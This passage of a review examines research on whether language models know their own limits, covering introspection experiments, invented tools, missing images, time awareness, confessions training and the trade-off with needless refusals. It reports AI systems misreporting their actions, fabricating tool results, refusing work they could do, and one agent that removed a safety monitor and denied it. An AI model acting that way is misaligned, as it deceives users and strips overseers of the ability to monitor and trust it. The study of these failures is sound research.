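### Models that predict their own answers

Researchers can also test for introspection without examining a model's internals, by checking whether the model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer hypothetical questions, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. The models predicted their own replies better than did other models trained on the same facts about those replies. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

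However, the models did worse when the reply they had to predict was long, and they were no better than other models at predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its likely reply internally and then report a property of it, which would be harder for long replies. A model that can do this might detect that it has no answer to a short factual question, but it probably could not work through hours of programming internally to predict whether the result will work.

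Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a further problem. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself well just because its habits of prediction match its habits of answering. A fair test needs a near twin. They studied 21 open models, using pairs of sentences of which only one was grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was

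log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English. If the model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a twin.

A model's self-reports matched its own internal states no better than they matched those of a twin that differed only in the random numbers used to start its training. Even within a single model, the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. The result was much the same when the models had to choose the next word of a text, including texts made of random words.

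These results are good evidence that a model's answers about language can come from somewhere other than the probabilities it uses to write. They are weaker evidence about current assistants. Only one family of models in the study, OLMo 2, had such twins, and those were base models, not assistants. The models also weren't trained to predict their own behavior, unlike those in *Looking Inward*.

### Concepts injected into a model

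Lindsey tested introspection more directly by changing a model's activations and asking whether it noticed. To get a vector for a word such as "dust," Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when someone asked about dust and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and report noticing something before it used the word. Without the last requirement, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own reply.

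With injections at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result. Base models had many false alarms and did no better than chance overall, which suggests that later training matters. Their poor performance is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the OLMo twins.

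A denial from such a model is weak evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 200 trials include an injection, and the model says yes on 20 of those and no on all the others. Every yes will be right, but 80 of the 180 noes, or 44%, will be wrong. If models detected their own limits this unevenly, an admission would be informative, but a user could infer very little from the model's confidence.

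In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model said it had meant to say it. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, at least sometimes, to judge whether it intended something. It may not use them when it makes false claims about past actions, such as having timed a run.

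### Whether the models detect an injection or just something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern, but they also often reported an injection on these trials. When the researchers let the models choose between "injection", "manipulated prompt" and "neither", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither".

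This is a serious objection to saying that these models monitor their internal states. But an instruction to be obsessed with a concept also changes a model's activations, so a model that reports an unusual thought about that concept is only partly wrong. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could observe its own states without being able to identify their source. They also had to use models other than Claude, because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations.

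The distinction matters less for everyday limits. If a vague signal that something was wrong led an assistant to check that the photo was there before describing it, the user would benefit whether or not this counted as introspection.

A further experiment comes closer to showing an internal signal that the model's answer doesn't reflect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, then asked the model whether it had detected any. It said it had in only 0.3% of cases. But a *logit lens*, which shows what token the model would favor if it stopped at an earlier layer, revealed clear signs of detection that weakened in the final layers.

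When the researchers put a document in the prompt arguing that AI systems can introspect, the detection rate rose to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. A greater willingness to say yes may explain part of this rise but not all of it, because the model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. The model was still often wrong, since perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.17 bits.

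Training can strengthen such reports further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training, with no false alarms. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may add a new mechanism for the task instead of revealing an ability the model already had. Either way, the result shows that a model that fails to report an internal change may still be able to learn to.

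### Reading image-free answers from a model's activity

Asadi and colleagues found that models often describe images that nobody supplied. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) asked whether probes of a model's internal states could detect this kind of answering. They studied two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and mainly examined answers given with the image present, since a model can ignore an image it has been given.

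Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, so the researchers created a substitute label by asking each question with and without its image. They labeled the reply given with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected to the missing image in the other reply. They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the wording changed the label, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the topic.

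On these matched cases, simple probes of the models' main activations were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the words of the replies was right 45% to 67% of the time. The probes beat it in every comparison, though once by only slightly more than a percentage point. On a larger, unmatched set, the word classifier beat these probes every time.

The study's main weakness is its labels. A model may give the same answer with and without the image because it ignored the image, or because the image confirmed what the question already suggested. For example, a model that guesses "no fracture" without an X-ray may say the same after examining a normal one. A model's objection to a missing image is also weak evidence about whether it used the image when it had one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are heuristic and that they did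 not test cause and effect.

The probes' best results need particular caution. Some probes received the difference between a model's activations with and without the image, including activations for the model's own replies, and were right 71% to 97% of the time on the matched cases. But the labels also depended on how similar the two replies were, so a probe could do well by detecting that one reply answered the question and the other said the image was missing, without any signal of how the model had used the image.

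Ben-Levi and colleagues also hypothesize that mirages have two causes. In some, the model answers from clues in the text, and in others it forms something like a false image internally. Their evidence is that probes worked best on a set of radiology questions with few textual clues, but a difference between question sets could have many other explanations.

### A better label for unsuitable images

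A follow-up, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, October 2026), avoids the labeling problem. The researchers showed models the right image for a question, a black image, or a real image of something else. Whether the image fits the question depends only on the input, so they did not have to infer the label from the models' replies.

They adapted the *Mirage Probes* code to these labels and ran it on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The probe, which also drew on the model's replies, had a discrimination score of 0.90. Others that used only activations from before the reply scored up to 0.87. Yet on a separate set of questions, the unmodified model answered as though the image supported the question for 74% of the black images, 38% of the wrong images from the same field and 24% of those from another field. Its activations contained a good deal of information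 about whether the image was suitable, but its answers often did not reflect it.

This is the strongest evidence here that a model can have a signal of a missing input and fail to act on it, but the signal may not be about the model's limits. A separate program that only compared the image with the question scored 0.92. The probes may have picked up the same mismatch from the activations, even if nothing in the model represents it as "I can't answer this."

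The test also used black images and wrong images, which differ from having no image. An image adds its own vectors to a model's input, so a probe could probably detect very easily that there was no image. Such a result would add little without a test of whether the model uses this information. Ferrando and colleagues ran such a test for unfamiliar names, but neither image study did.

### Facts that leave no trace inside the model

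When a model processes an unfamiliar name, its activations can reflect how few facts it has learned about that name. They may not reflect whether the app it is running in has a timer. Suppose two apps send the same text to the same model, and one of them separately starts a timer on the user's phone. The model's activations depend only on its parameters and its input, so they are identical in both apps, and the model could not determine by introspection which app it is running in.

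As with a missing image, the model does have evidence if the prompt lists the app's tools.

| What the model lacks | Where evidence of the lack could come from |
|---|---|
| Facts about an unfamiliar name | Weak recall when the model processes the name |
| An image | The input, which contains no image |
| A timer, when the prompt lists all the tools | The list |
| A timer, when the prompt says nothing about tools | No direct evidence |

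In the last case, the model can still recognize that its input doesn't mention a timer. It could honestly say that it can't start one itself and can't tell whether the app has one, but not that the app has none.

A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. The software applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model never receives the number. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a short sentence and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. They counted an accurate report as a limited form of introspection, because the temperature had influenced the sentence, which had then influenced the report.

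Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could make the same inference by reading the sentence. They compare the inference to learning from a thermometer that you have a fever. By their definition, introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get without using more computation.

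Researchers asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual or "crazy" sentences at various temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Their judgments about themselves were no better than chance, and no better than their judgments about other models. A model could in principle have done better than an outsider by comparing each chosen word with the probability it had given that word, but there was no sign that these models did so.

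Training models to predict their own behavior may not do much to improve their answers about their own nature and circumstances. Binder and colleagues tested models trained this way on a separate set of such questions and found no clear improvement over comparable models. Better access to its own likely answers would not help a model identify which tools a company has connected to it.

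## Trials of remedies

A company can tell a model which tools it has, or connect a missing one. A timer would have let ChatGPT time Husk's run, and a weather service would let a car's assistant advise against washing the car in the rain.

Spicker points out that a tool helps only if the model recognizes that the question depends on information it lacks, and if a suitable tool exists and returns usable data. Weather services exist, but no service reports how dirty a particular car is. Recognizing the need can be harder, because models learn in training to call tools for familiar kinds of question, and "Should I drive to the car wash today?" looks like one that general knowledge could answer. An assistant with a weather tool might therefore reply that washing protects the paint, without ever checking the weather.

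Calling tools too often is also a fault, because each call takes time and usually costs money. A fair test has to count needless calls as well as missed ones.

### Timestamps and out-of-date information

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built such a test from 76 scenarios. Some involve records that hardly change, and others involve things like stock markets, which can change within seconds. In each conversation, the assistant looks something up or carries out a request. After a short, medium or long gap, the user asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it still held. At least five people judged whether the assistant should call a tool again or answer from the earlier result. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases, out of 5,592, in which the judges were confident.

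Their score gives equal weight to the two kinds of case:

score = ½ × (share of wanted calls that the model made + share of unwanted calls that it avoided)

A model that always calls a tool makes 100% of the wanted calls but avoids 0% of the unwanted ones, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A model that made 70% of the wanted calls and avoided 60% of the unwanted ones would score 65%.

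Without any information about time, the best of the 18 models scored just above 55%. When every message had a timestamp, the highest score was still no more than 65%. Most models did respond to the timestamps, but by calling tools more often in both kinds of case.

Scores improved little when the researchers stated how much time had passed, so difficulty subtracting timestamps was apparently not the models' problem. Timestamps appeared in the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models less than 4% of the time. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, so they may use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old a result is. These results are good evidence that a model can have information about time and not use it.

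The test by Cheng and colleagues is weaker evidence about the egg timer, because they never asked the models how much time had passed. They also cite earlier work in which models did fairly well on direct questions about time. An assistant with timestamps might correctly tell the cook that six minutes have passed but still give an hour-old share price as if it were current. The models in the test are old, but the problem has probably not disappeared, since the newer agents in AgentTime had very mixed success using a clock to control their running time.

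The researchers tried to improve the models' choices in three ways. A line in the system prompt telling the model to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, but most others only slightly. The third method was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. It produced large gains in open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

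The researchers trained on some scenarios and tested on others, so the models can't have succeeded just by memorizing cases. But the same few patterns of follow-up question appear throughout the dataset, such as repeating a request or asking whether a booking still stands. The models may have learned when people want a new call in those patterns without becoming better at handling time in other situations.

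### Telling the model what it has

Stating a product's abilities in the system prompt takes less work than building a tool, but the statement has to be true when the model reads it. "You have no clock" becomes false when the company adds a timer, and a model that relies on the line will then deny an ability it has. Abilities can also differ between users, as when OpenAI first offered background agents in Chicago but not in London. It is safer for the product's software to write the line from its current settings, so that "Attachments: 0" appears only when there are no attachments.

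Lines stating the number of attachments do influence models, as Asadi and colleagues found when they falsely listed one attachment. A true count of zero might reduce invented descriptions of images, but their result doesn't show by how much. A direct test would compare replies with and without the count. It would also include conversations that contain an image, to check that the line doesn't make models overlook real ones.

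A system prompt can also discourage false denials. The Claude app's prompt, for example, requires the model to search for hidden tools before saying it lacks one. This adds an extra search whenever the tool really is missing.

### Inventing tools that are not there

Instructions may do little if training has taught a model to act as though tools are always available. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this by writing two requests for each of 296 tools. Each request required its particular tool, such as one that gives the current time in a named place. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator when the user wanted the weather. Another language model judged whether each reply invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

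The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use tools better. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and another called tools directly. They then tried two remedies on the version that reasoned. The reward in the last column measures success on tasks where the tools are available.

| | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
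|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, with an instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, with DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning doubled the task reward but also led the model to make up tools in nine out of ten cases. Its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than three points, so a general decline in that ability does not explain the change. Training on school mathematics without tools also made these failures more frequent.

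Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase. The comparison only partly supports this, because the version that reasoned also learned the task much better. Some of its extra failures may come from having learned more thoroughly to call tools. Comparing versions at equal task reward would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning the task better.

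The researchers also tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. When no tool was available, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests out of 296, which could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, which is much less likely to be chance. With no tool, both models failed far less often than the specially trained one, so reasoning doesn't inevitably cause a model to invent tools nine times out of ten.

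The instruction forbade the model to use tools that the prompt had not provided. It barely lowered task reward, but it also barely reduced the failures. It gives a rule, and the model still has to work out how the rule applies. "You have no tools in this conversation" would come closer to stating what the model has, and might work better.

DPO did much more, reversing about 62% of the increase in failures with no tool, but it also reversed about 48% of the gain in task reward. The model still invented tools more often than before any of this training. In the training examples with a missing tool, the preferred reply admitted the tool was missing and the rejected one made up a result. Other examples, meant to keep the model from becoming passive, included the tool and favored a reply that used it over one that refused.

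Two remedies tried on one small model can't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that reducing these failures "unavoidably degrades utility." OpenAI's training of GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks suggests that a large model can get much better at handling missing tools and images, though OpenAI did not publish how that training affected the model's other abilities.

### Declining when a fact is missing

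A search tool lets a model overcome many limits on its knowledge, as when Gemini 3 looked up the year for Karpathy. If search is unavailable or finds nothing, the model should abstain, and developers can train it to by giving abstentions a higher reward than wrong answers.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Qwen3-8B answered about 45 of every 100 factual questions after training, getting 18 right and 27 wrong. If it had answered all 100 at its earlier accuracy of 22.3%, it would have given about 22 right answers and 78 wrong ones. On that assumption, the training prevented roughly 51 wrong answers but also roughly four right ones.

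That trade-off would be worthwhile in most settings, partly because the model was initially wrong so often. A model that is right 90% of the time has far fewer errors to remove and many more right answers to lose. The reward also has to discourage guessing without making the model abstain constantly, and the penalty rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues is one way to set that balance.

GPT-5 Thinking improved much more on missing charts than on unknown facts, which suggests that training on one kind of limit may also do little to reduce errors about another.

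### Rewarding consistent judgments of ability

Models can get around some limits with tools, such as a calculator for long multiplication. Writing out the steps can also help, though the instruction that corrected the car wash answer in a short prompt failed in a longer one. For other tasks, the model needs to predict that it will fail. It may not learn to do this from experience within a conversation. The Sonnet models that learned from failed coding contracts mainly took fewer jobs and did not choose better ones.

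Training could use a record of which tasks the model had solved, but somebody has to check the solutions. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to avoid most of that work by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. The model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges each one eight times. The reward is

r = number of judgments that match the majority ÷ 8

If the model calls a task feasible six times and infeasible twice, r is 0.75. If it calls an impossible task feasible all eight times, r is 1, because the formula doesn't include whether the model can do the task. Humans checked the model's work only at the start, when graduate-level students checked its solutions to 50 feasible examples and the researchers checked its reasons for rejecting 50 others.

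The published settings list the temperature for these judgments as zero. At that temperature, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so all eight judgments would agree and every task would earn about the same reward, unless something else varied between the judgments.

During training, the models learned to earn more reward by writing tasks that were very easy or needlessly complicated. Kale and Dhami added filters to stop this. One removed tasks that mentioned images, videos or model training, partly because these text-only models already identified such tasks as beyond their abilities. This suggests that models can easily state some limits when asked whether a task is feasible. Because of this filter, the training did not cover the limit behind invented descriptions of photographs.

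The researchers trained two models for 30 rounds. They measured how often each model's later judgments matched its original ones, and also used SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with itself | 33.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, agreement with itself | 39.2% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SelfAware | 56.1% | 63.1% |
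| Qwen 2.5 7B, SelfAware | 62.2% | 68.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 28% is relative. Llama's score rose from 33.6 to 43.0, and after training the model still contradicted itself on more than half of its own tasks. The training also rewarded something close to agreement, so better agreement does not show that the models learned what they can do.

SelfAware offers more independent evidence, but the result there is also hard to interpret. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

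F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The test had 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. If F1 measures detection of the unanswerable ones, a program that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7%, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Llama scored below that even after training, and Qwen scored only slightly above it. The gains could therefore come from better judgment or from a greater tendency to call questions unanswerable. Publishing precision and recall separately would help distinguish these explanations.

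The models also sometimes confused what they cannot do with what they should not do. One of Qwen's "infeasible" tasks was to extract social security numbers and credit card details from customers' emails. A model should decline that request, but it may well be able to write a program that does this. If training reinforces such labels, the model may refuse more consistently without learning anything about where it is likely to fail.

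KnowRL needs few human labels, so it would be valuable if it worked. Trials so far have used only English and models with up to 8 billion parameters, and have not compared KnowRL with any competing method.

### A separate report after the answer

All these remedies try to change the answer. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a different approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. They rewarded this "confession" only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that had bluffed could therefore admit it without losing any reward.

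OpenAI reported that, across tests meant to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases with nothing to confess, so the share of misbehavior that the model failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

Confessions depend on the model recognizing what went wrong, so they are better suited to cases where the model failed to use information it had than to cases where it lacked the information. ChatGPT might confess that it hadn't run a timer, because nothing in the conversation shows that it did. An agent that has misread a bug and believes its fix is sound has nothing to confess, even if it is honest. The reviewers that gave high estimates to failing code would probably have the same problem.

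That difference could make confessions useful for diagnosis. Suppose a model describes a photograph that was never provided, then confesses that there wasn't one. The model had evidence that the photograph was missing, but the request for a description did not prompt it to say so. As with any later admission, though, the model might not have worked this out until it was asked.

Confessions also leave the false answer in place. A product has to show the confession to the user or use it to withdraw the answer, and generating the extra text costs money. An unnecessary confession may lead someone to discard correct work.

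### What the developers' rules ask for

Developers also publish general rules for what their models should say about themselves. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, updated on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, an assistant should not claim to have timed a run or reported a conversation when it has not.

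OpenAI's revised Model Spec has a narrower rule about memory. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the model must not make unsupported claims about what a system has stored, deleted or forgotten, and must distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. The memory rule would apply to a case like Lemkin's, in which Replit's agent wrongly said it had destroyed every version of his database.

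Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets a similar but more general standard of honesty. Under it, Claude should express no more and no less confidence than it has, acknowledge when it lacks knowledge, and not mislead people about itself or its reasoning. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere, and should not treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. The last point matters because a rule against false claims of ability would not prevent under-claiming.

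Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's principles and rules for action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. For claims about abilities, a specific rule is easier to check than a general disposition to be calibrated. A tester can check the rule about deletion, for example, by asking a model what it deleted and comparing the reply with the system's records. The general disposition, however, covers cases that nobody thought to list.

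The rules also affect behavior only as far as training succeeds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. She notes that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The effect of the October rules on false claims is still unknown, as OpenAI says it is exploring new training methods and will share results later.

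Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for claims about abilities would be a prompt with an incomplete list of tools. If the list doesn't mention a timer, the model should neither say it has one nor deny that the app does, and a simple rule to be truthful doesn't make that easy.

### The price of needless refusals

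Any remedy that makes a model more cautious may also make it refuse requests it could have fulfilled, or deny abilities it has. Suppose that, in every hundred requests, a remedy reduces false claims from 20 to 5 but raises needless refusals from 2 to 12. Let F be the cost of a false claim and R the cost of a needless refusal. The total cost is

before: 20F + 2R

after: 5F + 12R

The remedy saves 15F and adds 10R, so it is worthwhile if F is more than two-thirds of R.

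| Cost of a false claim | Cost of a needless refusal | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 46 |
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 29 |
| 10 | 1 | 202 | 62 |

With the remedy, the model makes more needless refusals than false claims. The remedy still helps if the two errors are equally bad, but it does harm if a needless refusal is twice as bad as a false claim.

The harm an error can do depends on the request. When a patient's photo of a mole fails to upload, an invented diagnosis could cause panic or delay treatment, while attaching the photo again takes a few seconds. For Lemkin, the false denial was the more serious error, because he could have lost his data. A single level of caution for a whole product will be wrong in one of these cases.

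The calculation also changes if the rates come from separate tests, as they often do. Suppose that the fall from 20% to 5% comes from a set of impossible requests, and the rise from 2% to 12% from a set of possible ones. If a share q of real requests is impossible, the remedy is worthwhile only when

15 × q × F > 10 × (1 − q) × R

If half of requests are impossible, F has to be more than two-thirds of R. If only 5% are impossible, F has to be at least 12.7 times R, and at 1%, 66 times R. A remedy that does very well on a benchmark where most requests are missing their images could therefore make an assistant worse for people who nearly always attach them.

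A developer can reduce R as well as the number of refusals. The reply "I don't see a photo. Could you attach it again?" gives the user a next step, whereas "I can't view images" may lead someone to give up on a product that can view them. A test should not count the two replies as the same error, but a grader that records only whether the model answered will score them the same.

Some remedies can reduce both unfounded answers and needless refusals. Software that counts attachments can warn the model only when a photo is missing, so the model has no reason to refuse when one is there. No comparable check exists for whether a model has learned the name of a village shop's owner, so a model made more cautious about facts will usually withhold some right answers.
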